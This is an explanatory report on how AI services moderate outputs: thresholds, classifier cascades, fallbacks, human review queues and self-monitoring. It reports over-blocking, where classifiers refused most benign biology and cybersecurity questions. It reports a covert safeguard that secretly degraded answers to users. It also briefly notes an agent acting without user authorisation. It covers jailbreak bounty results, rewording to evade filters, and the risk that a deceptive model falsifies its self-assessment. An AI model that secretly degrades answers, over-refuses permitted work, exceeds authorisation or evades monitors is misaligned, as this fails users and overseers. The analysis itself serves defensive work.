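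The guarantee holds even when confidence is poorly calibrated, but better confidence estimates increase coverage. Jung and colleagues improved theirs by showing the model examples of different people's preferences and averaging its answers, as if several people had judged the pair. On one dataset, this cut GPT-4's calibration error from 21.7% to 9.5%. The pairs the system declined to judge were also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of human judges agreed with the majority on those pairs, compared with 90.2% on the pairs it decided. Reviewers are therefore likely to make more errors on the uncertain cases a service sends them than on typical items.

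An overall limit on mistakes is almost useless for rare harms, because a classifier that released everything could meet it. Operators need a separate limit on the share of released outputs that are violations, and checking it takes many labels because violations are rare. To show with 90% confidence that at most 1 released output in 10,000 is a violation, they would have to label about 23,000 released outputs without finding one. About 1 in 9,900 of the invented service's released outputs is a violation, so a sample of 23,000 would contain about two on average and would usually fail.

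The procedure also assumes that future items come from the same source as the calibration set. To see what happens when this assumption fails, Jung and colleagues calibrated the system on replies from one group of chatbots and tested it on replies from another. The system still met its targets more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. However, the replies all came from the same site, and none came from users trying to evade a filter. Retraining the classifier also breaks the assumption, so the system that Zhang and colleagues built recalculates its threshold as it learns.

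### Groups for whom confidence is misleading

A guarantee about average risk can hold while risk stays high for particular groups. Jones and colleagues trained classifiers on five datasets and divided each dataset into groups, such as toxic comments that mention Christianity. When they raised the confidence threshold so that the classifiers abstained more often, average accuracy on the remaining decisions improved on all five datasets. But accuracy for the group that started with the lowest accuracy rose less than for the others, or fell.

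On a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of all items raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. In identifying hair colour from photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more. Results for the worst group were mixed on the toxic-comment dataset, where the task is most like a safety classifier's.

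A classifier can make confident mistakes when it learns a shortcut that works for most examples but fails for one group. For example, a model meant to detect fluid around the lungs may learn to recognise the chest tubes doctors use to treat it. It will then miss the fluid in untreated patients, possibly with high confidence.

Suppose a safety classifier judges 100 messages from a group whose dialect it handles badly and gets 60 right. It is confident about 50 of the messages, but only 20 of those judgments are correct. If people review the other 50, the accuracy of the automatic decisions drops from 60% to 40%. The group is still better off if the reviewers are accurate, because total mistakes fall from 40 to 30. But mistakes could fall to zero for a group whose messages the classifier misjudges only when it is unsure. Raising the threshold further would not help the first group much, because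 its remaining mistakes are among the confident decisions.

Jones and colleagues reduced the problem with a training method that concentrates on whichever group the model currently performs worst on, so that groups started with similar accuracy. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group. The method requires group labels during training, which a chat service may not have or want to collect. Zhang and colleagues found that learning from reviews can also reduce differences between groups, because each human answer changes the scores of similar items. That helps only if people sometimes review the items the classifier is confidently wrong about.

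### What happened when Meta raised its thresholds

In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publicly announced a change to its thresholds, which large platforms rarely do. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content" (Tech Policy Press transcript). He acknowledged a trade-off, which Truth on the Market (2025) described as a choice between removing too much good speech and leaving up too much bad speech. In terms of the cost rule, Meta had raised B relative to L.

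Meta changed its thresholds only for some harms. It kept scanning for illegal and severe violations but began relying more on user reports for milder ones. It also relaxed its policy on hateful conduct and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, so we cannot attribute everything that followed to the new thresholds.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company raised its automated systems' thresholds, required several layers of review before some removals and switched off systems that made too many mistakes. It also began using language models to take posts out of review queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rules. This left reviewers more time for probable violations.

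Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes. It says it halved the number of mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide figures, with precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

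Social Media Today pointed out that a platform that removes less will make fewer mistaken removals even if its judgment does not improve. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and on 5.1 million pieces of bullying, down from 7.9 million. Meta's precision figures suggest that its judgment improved too, but by less than the drop in mistakes implies. If the share of removals that were mistakes fell from 15% to 9%, for example, that alone would cut mistakes by 40%. For mistakes to fall by 75%, removals would also have to fall by almost 60%. The comparison is rough because the precision figures are worldwide and the 75% is for the United States.

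Meta also estimates the prevalence of violating content as a share of views. It reports little change for most kinds of violation, but the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06%–0.07% at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% in early 2025. Meta attributed the increase partly to people sharing more of it and partly to its own efforts to reduce mistakes. It attributed a further rise in the second quarter to those efforts alone.

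Later changes are harder to interpret. Prevalence reached 0.19% to 0.20% in the third quarter of 2025, when Meta said that new training and procedures for reviewers had changed how they labelled the samples. It fell to between 0.15% and 0.16% in the next quarter after Meta adjusted its automatic detection, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026 it had returned to 0.20% to 0.21%, which Meta attributed to world events. Prevalence has roughly tripled since the thresholds changed, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from that change.

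Outside researchers have found larger increases in narrower samples. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Hateful comments also quadrupled, according to *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Anti-Defamation League found a nearly fivefold rise in antisemitic comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress, according to The Jerusalem Post.

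Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the Center counted threats with language models that were about 79% accurate on manual checks. Because violent threats are rare, accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the flagged comments were real threats. But errors at a steady rate would not produce a fourfold rise unless the number of comments also grew. A bigger weakness is that the count has no comparison group. A new president took office at the start of the second period, and political violence that year included the killing of the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman. Either could have increased threats whatever the thresholds were.

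Meta disputes the Center's conclusions and says its own reports show no rise in hateful conduct during 2025, according to the news summary site Particle News. Both sets of figures could be right, because comments aimed at politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. Threats against politicians could quadruple without noticeably changing the platform's average.

The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, including the removal of LGBTQ+ content, and hoped the looser rules would apply to everyone. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, said Meta had announced the changes hastily. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board asked Meta to assess whether less automatic detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in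 crisis. Worldwide averages for precision and prevalence would not show these regional differences.

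## Automatic second checks, refusals and fallback to a weaker model

Human review is too slow and expensive for most chat replies, so services usually send an uncertain case to another model first. Engineers call this series of checks a cascade. A classifier that uses little compute scores everything and passes suspicious items to a more accurate one that uses more.

### Why the first check can flag too much

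The first classifier in a cascade sends the items it flags to a second classifier instead of blocking them. A false positive at this stage uses a little computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so operators can set the threshold low. A miss is more serious, because the second classifier never sees the item.

Suppose the invented service, with 1,000,000 outputs and 1,000 violations a day, adds a classifier that uses less compute than its existing one and runs before it. The new classifier flags 99% of violations and 10% of harmless outputs. If the service refused every flagged output, it would block 99,900 harmless outputs a day. If it instead sent the flagged outputs to the existing classifier, that classifier would check only about a tenth of all outputs, and the new one would miss only ten violations a day.

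The cascade's precision depends on whether the two classifiers make the same mistakes. The existing classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. If its mistakes are unrelated to the cheap classifier's, it will flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless outputs it receives, along with 891 violations, and precision will rise from 8% to 47%. But if the cheap classifier also flags every harmless output that the existing one wrongly flags, all 9,990 false positives will pass through both stages. Precision will then stay at 8%, and the cascade will save money without improving decisions. Operators therefore have reason to combine classifiers that work in different ways.

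### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, describes a working cascade of classifiers in unusual detail. Anthropic built the cascade to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains the classifiers on artificial examples based on a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution.

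Anthropic's previous system used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the reply. Some harmful replies look harmless without the request, so Anthropic replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It reads the request first, then checks the reply in batches as Claude writes it, taking the request into account. The new classifier resisted attacks better but cost about 50% more to run.

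To reduce the cost, they split the work between two exchange classifiers. A small model reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a second classifier, which costs about three times as much to run and is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers set the two thresholds differently:

- They set the first low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks that testers had written in earlier exercises.
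- They set the second so that the classifier, running alone, would flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

The first threshold limits missed attacks and the second limits false alarms. Both methods work without calibrated scores, but they need examples that resemble real use. The single exchange classifier was also set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but it refused only 0.038% of Claude's actual traffic.

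The small first classifier accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute. If the second classifier uses 1 unit per exchange it reads, the first uses about 0.33 on every exchange, while the second adds only 0.10 on average because it reads a tenth of them. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, although a more efficient second-stage model would have cut compute threefold on its own.

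In the next version, the researchers replaced the first classifier with a linear probe that reads the activations of the Claude model it protects. They estimate that a probe on one open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5, and the system combines their logits:

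final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

For example, a probe logit of 1 (a score of 0.73) and a classifier logit of −3 (a score of 0.05) give a final logit of −0.8 (a score of 0.31). The second check greatly lowers the score but leaves it well above zero. Combining the two works well because their scores on attempted attacks were less alike than those of two separate classifiers. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

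Anthropic tested this version from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, where a classifier runs on live traffic but doesn't act on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have produced 110 times as many refusals. The system used about an eighth as much compute as the earlier cascade and a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier.

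To measure robustness, Anthropic offered testers rewards for getting detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
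| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the previous generation's rate. The counts are too small to rank the three. The version with a probe had only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but at the two-stage cascade's rate that many attempts would produce 1.7 on average, so the result is weak evidence that the version with a probe is safer. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards over time.

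No tester in the reward programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions against either cascade. Experts outside the programme found such attacks against the first cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

How much refusals improved depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% it reported for an earlier system in 2025. Compared with the previous generation in the table, refusals fell by only about a third, and the cascade without a probe refused even less. The probe's clearest benefit is that it takes little compute.

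### The safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with classifiers that covered weapons and also blocked many cybersecurity requests and most questions about biology and chemistry. In these fields, the same knowledge often serves both harmful and legitimate work.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safety margin as the set of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers deliberately block, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely while missing fewer dangerous requests. The margin also helps protect against jailbreaks, because an attack that gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches requests that are probably harmless.

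In July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers were meant to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
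| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin catches some |

High-risk dual-use requests raise the same problem as the plant toxin question, because a security consultant and a criminal may send identical requests. Anthropic is addressing this with verification programmes that give vetted security and life-science professionals access to models with looser safeguards.

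Soon after launch, the margin grew again. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic says the technique had exposed only routine defensive work and that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, could find the same software flaws. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the fallback model could apparently do the work that the classifier now stopped Fable 5 from doing. Blocking these requests therefore gave little direct protection, and the main benefit was a larger buffer.

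### When a fallback is better than a refusal

A fallback makes a wide safety margin less costly, because a user with a harmless request still gets an answer. We can add it to the earlier cost rule, in which releasing a violation costs 100 and refusing a harmless request costs 5. Suppose a weaker answer costs the harmless user only 1, and the weaker model gives a malicious user a tenth as much help (both figures are invented). If p is the probability of a violation, the average costs are:

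| Decision | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Release the stronger model's answer | 100p |
| Fall back to the weaker model | (1 − p) + 10p |
| Refuse | 5(1 − p) |

Fallback has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.011 and 0.29. Without it, a service with no reviewers would refuse everything above 0.048. A service with a fallback should therefore intervene on much weaker suspicion but refuse only on much stronger suspicion. This depends on the second model being much less helpful to an attacker than the main model. If it gave half as much help instead of a tenth, the service should refuse above about 0.07.

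At launch, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 when classifiers detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that users always received a notice. We cannot compare this figure directly with the 0.05% for the weapons classifiers, because a session may contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers covered far more subjects.

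Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards. A retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in August. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

The same announcement describes the change as a 60% reduction in false positives. But Anthropic had also begun allowing Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, so some of the reduction came from a looser policy rather than a more accurate classifier. Requests for penetration testing and exploit writing still go to an Opus model. In its safety report on Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it again chose a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable in cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

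### The safeguard that users could not see

One of Fable 5's original safeguards worked without showing a notice. If a request was about developing the most advanced language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make its help less effective.

According to the model's system card, quoted in Willison (2026), the safeguard's methods included changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's activations and using a small set of additional trained weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

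Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the passage was part of a 319-page document and that AI researchers began objecting within hours of the model's release. Critics argued that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

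Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers' programs would receive a reason for the refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company believed it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives.

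This argument has some merit, because attackers learn from every visible block that an attempt has failed. But secrecy also hides mistakes, because a user who wrongly received a weakened answer would have had no reason to suspect a safeguard and report it. Outsiders also could not have checked the claim that there were few false positives. Goldman quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

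### What blocking harmless requests costs users

Developers complained about the visible safeguards too. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the interventions as a major source of criticism. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the launch settings "a little too trigger-happy".

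Independent tests show that a model's score can depend heavily on whether blocked questions get a fallback answer or a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports results from Vals AI, a company that tests models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers had blocked. When Vals AI counted each block as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

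The difference of about 38 percentage points comes from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5's classifiers must have blocked at least 38% of the test, which consists of exam questions and not attempts to build weapons. The fallback made up for most of this loss in the Claude app, but it would have made up for none of it in a developer's program that treated a refusal as the end of the task.

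Across Vals AI's main index, the same change in scoring lowered Fable 5's result only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The effect was almost entirely limited to a few subjects. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, while another tester, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index. A biologist could therefore trigger the safeguard almost every time, even though Anthropic's average is fewer than 5% of sessions.

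The loss was larger on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on extended work, the classifiers intervened on about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The two groups contain different tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole gap.

Fallbacks also make it harder to know which model a test has measured. Claude Code recorded switches in separate log entries, not in the answers, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model wrote each answer. Anthropic used two methods to score interrupted tasks in its own tests of Fable 5.1. On one computer-use test, a task interrupted by the safeguards scored zero, but on most other tests an Opus model finished the task and its result counted.

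Anthropic defends the strict settings by saying that they allowed an earlier general release, and that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Most users were better off than they would have been with that delay. A biologist using the Claude app lost little, because Opus 4.8 would have been the best public Claude model during the wait anyway.

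The defence is weaker for developers, who by default received a refusal instead of a fallback answer from Opus 4.8. It also depends on the strict settings being temporary. Anthropic has relaxed them considerably, but professional biology research still needs special access.

### How OpenAI and DoorDash arrange their checks

OpenAI's safeguards against biological weapons also work in stages. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a fast classifier first checks only whether a conversation is about biology, and a classifier that uses more compute then examines the conversations that are. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempted misuse instead. A topic filter sends every pharmacology student's question to the second stage, but it avoids mistakes about intent in the first stage.

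OpenAI also trains the model itself to refuse. In tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Even at the higher rate, if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that check the conversation, along with monitors that can stop the model's own unauthorised actions.

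OpenAI also varies its limits by user. It trained Astra to refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers high-risk. For users it believes are under 18, it applies stricter thresholds to subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders. The same text can be more likely to signal misuse or cause harm when it comes from one user than from another. Anthropic's verification programmes use the same principle to loosen safeguards for people the company has vetted.

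OpenAI can switch a user to a different model for reasons other than a failed safety check. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. Users who reach their usage limits get a smaller version. A user therefore can't tell that a safeguard caused a switch unless the service says so.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI accepted some over-blocking at launch. It expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it intended in the long run, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

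DoorDash, a delivery company, uses a cascade to check chat messages on its marketplace. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes how this cascade replaced an expensive system that relied entirely on language models. Fast internal models now handle the obvious cases, and a language model scores the rest for several kinds of problem. The system processes millions of messages a day, and DoorDash reports fewer safety incidents and shorter delays. Staff can also change the rules without writing code and test them on past messages before using them.

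## Which outputs reach a human reviewer, and in what order

Even after the automatic checks, a large service flags more items than its reviewers can read, so it has to choose which ones they see first. A late review may prevent little harm.

### What companies send to people

AI companies publish some of their reasons for sending cases to human reviewers, but seldom say how many they send. For the OpenAI models it hosts, Microsoft sends a case to a person when an automated reviewer is not confident enough. Its documentation also says it looks for patterns in a customer's use, based on how often the system detects harmful content and how severe that content is.

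Anthropic also looks for patterns across an account. In its older statement on misuse, it says it tracks violations by users and customers and starts reviews under rules and thresholds that it keeps adjusting.

Severity alone can bring a conversation to a reviewer. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Florida case in which Anthropic's monitoring flagged a user's threats of a shooting. According to the arrest report, a review team read the messages because they were so severe, and the company then told the police. Brinsa objects that Anthropic does not publish its threshold for such decisions or what happens to conversations that fall below it.

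Google offers other companies the Content Safety API, which assigns images and videos a priority for review. A higher priority means the material is more likely to be abusive, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind*.

These reasons lead to different review orders. A conversation that almost certainly breaks the policy comes first if the service ranks by the likelihood of a violation and last if it ranks by the classifier's uncertainty.

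### How Claude rates its own conversations

In October 2026 Anthropic described a method that gives conversations a priority score for human review. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, explain how Claude assesses its own conversations, and 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), a Chinese news article about the method, describes what happens to the results:

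1. Claude answers the user as usual.
2. The system adds a short hidden instruction that asks Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation.
3. Claude writes a brief assessment. It states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.
4. The system leaves the instruction and the assessment out of the rest of the conversation, and the user sees neither.
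5. Every night, the system groups the flags by organisation. Accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to Anthropic's safety team.

Self-assessment takes little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in its KV cache, which stores them so the model doesn't have to process the same text again. A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation itself. Self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation on real traffic, according to 凤凰网, while some separate safety models use nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

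Anthropic trained Claude to do this in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to improve Claude's assessments on six criteria, including how close its priority score came to the stronger model's.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier had rated high priority. The false-positive rate was 1%. These figures measure agreement with the classifier. They don't show what share of all real violations self-assessment catches, because Claude isn't penalized for missing a harmful conversation that the classifier also missed. Claude also learned from a stronger model's assessments, so it may have picked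 up that model's blind spots.

In a test of four model sizes, larger models caught far more violations. At the same false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% and the largest 96%. The researchers also left whole subjects, such as cyberattacks or financial fraud, out of the training data. Claude still caught more than 80% of the fraud, which suggests that it was applying a general understanding of harm and not just matching examples.

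At the invented service, self-assessment would flag about 780 violations and 9,990 harmless outputs a day. Grouping the flags by account helps distinguish accounts that send harmful requests from innocent ones. If an innocent account sends 100 requests a day and the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more false flags is less than 1 in 10 million. An account that sends 100 harmful requests would get about 78 flags. But errors are rarely independent. A toxicology laboratory that asks the same kind of question all day could get many false flags, so a person still has to read some of the conversations.

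Anthropic has used the method since June 2026 and says it has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed. One investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer. The method also led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate investment scams. Some flags were for actions that Claude itself had taken as an agent without the user's authorisation.

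O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a jailbreak persuading Claude to help with something harmful may also persuade it that the conversation was harmless. A small separate classifier is worse at interpreting the conversation, but the attacker has not been trying to manipulate it throughout.

When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes the weak result to attackers seeing which messages the filter blocked and rewording them. Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment for background monitoring, which gives attackers no such feedback. But some of the successful attacks may also have fooled the assessment, as O'Shei fears, and the published success rates don't distinguish between the two explanations.

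O'Shei recommends keeping independent controls alongside self-assessment, and Anthropic does use self-assessment as one layer among several. Independent controls would matter even more if a future model became deceptive, since a model that misleads the user could also falsify its self-assessment.

### How OpenAI finds child sexual abuse material

OpenAI automatically checks uploaded images for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in two ways. Hash matching compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and a classifier flags possible new abuse images for OpenAI's experts to review.

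OpenAI bans the accounts involved and reports every case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. If there is evidence of ongoing abuse, OpenAI investigates further and sends NCMEC a supplementary report for priority handling. Urgency therefore affects the order of work on confirmed cases, as well as the order in which people first see them.

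In November 2026 OpenAI released a new image classifier, free to vetted organisations. In a test on images that users had uploaded, the company estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 10,000 images, of which 1,000 were abusive, the new one would flag 5,200 with roughly the same 1,000 among them. Precision would rise from 10% to 19%, and reviewers would have to look at 4,800 fewer harmless images. (The starting figures are invented, but OpenAI also says that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.)

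Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results that cannot be compared directly. At fal, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse images. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. SafetyKit's figure measures recall, while the other two describe what happened to flagged items. Those two are not comparable either, because fal counted only high-confidence flags and a ban requires more than a correct flag.

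OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that describes how a model works and how well it performs. It has sections on how the classifier performs for different demographic groups and how to interpret precision in live traffic. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed the card in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, saying that platforms had relied on a very small number of classifiers whose makers disclosed little about their performance. Without performance figures, a platform can't estimate how many reviewers it needs or what share of their time will go to false alarms.

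### What nobody can review when the provider keeps no data

Human review after release requires a record of what the model wrote. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the AI company does not keep their prompts and replies. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but the company cannot read the exchange later or compare it with the customer's other requests.

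This gap is serious because an attacker can divide a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites Anthropic's September account of an attack on about 50 organisations. An AI agent gave parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords and other credentials from one session to the next. Misuse of a customer's stolen credentials is also hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026).

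Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a public beta on November 23, 2026. The customer stores the prompts and replies in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems can read them there and look for patterns across many requests. When the systems find a pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team then reads the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*).

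The scheme thus makes human review possible again, but the customer does the reviewing. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, a regulated company's security team now has to deal with the alerts itself.

A customer has good reason to investigate a stolen account, a dishonest employee or an AI agent that breaks into an internal database, but much less reason to report misuse that its own managers ordered. Anthropic offers the scheme only to eligible organisations, which may reduce this risk. It does not use the data to train its models or classifiers, so it does not learn from these cases directly.

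A configuration mistake can also keep conversations from reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of dangerous biology requests and the logging of flagged ones in contractors' conversations, so the flags never reached any review process. Anthropic could search the conversations later because it still had the raw transcripts, which it would not have had under zero data retention. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over all of the human messages from the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

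### What one review is worth

A review is valuable only if it can change what happens to the item. We can work out its value from the earlier costs of releasing a violation (L), blocking a harmless output (B) and reviewing an item (R). For an output with probability p of being a violation, a perfect reviewer removes the expected cost of the cheaper automatic decision, so the value of a review is:

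value = min[pL, (1 − p)B] − R

Below a certain probability the service would release the output, and a review becomes more valuable as p rises because it is more likely to catch a violation. Above that probability the service would refuse, and a review becomes less valuable as p rises because it is less likely to rescue a harmless output. The peak is where the two automatic decisions cost the same:

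p = B ÷ (L + B)

With L = 100, B = 5 and R = 1, a review is worth the most, 3.76, at a probability of about 5%. It is worth only 1.5 at 50%, and its value is negative at 90%.

For the invented service, the average values are:

| Score | Outputs | Actual share of violations | Decision without review | Value of one review |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Below 0.2 | 989,110 | 0.01% | Release | −0.99 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 6,890 | 1.5% | Release | 0.45 |
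| 0.5 to 0.9 | 3,000 | 10% | Refuse | 3.50 |
| Above 0.9 | 1,000 | 50% | Refuse | 1.50 |

The classifier flags 10,890 outputs a day, the total of the lower three rows. Suppose the reviewers have time for only 2,000. The table below compares three ways to choose which outputs they review, first with perfect reviewers and then with reviewers who release 10% of violations and refuse 5% of harmless outputs, as assumed earlier.

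| Which 2,000 to review | Violations among them | Value, perfect reviewers | Value, with errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest scores first | 600 | 5,000 | −1,350 |
| Only scores from 0.5 to 0.9 | 200 | 7,000 | 4,550 |
| Random flagged outputs | 165 | 2,800 | 660 |

Reviewing the middle range of scores first is more useful than starting with the highest scores, even though it finds only a third as many violations. The service would have refused the high-scoring violations anyway. Reviewers who start in the middle range approve 1,800 harmless outputs that the service would otherwise have blocked, compared with 1,400 if they start at the top. A team that judges its queue by the number of violations found would therefore choose the wrong order.

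If reviewers make mistakes, reviewing the highest-scoring outputs first is worse than having no reviewers. Half the outputs with scores above 0.9 are violations, and one in ten of the violations that reviewers see reaches a user.

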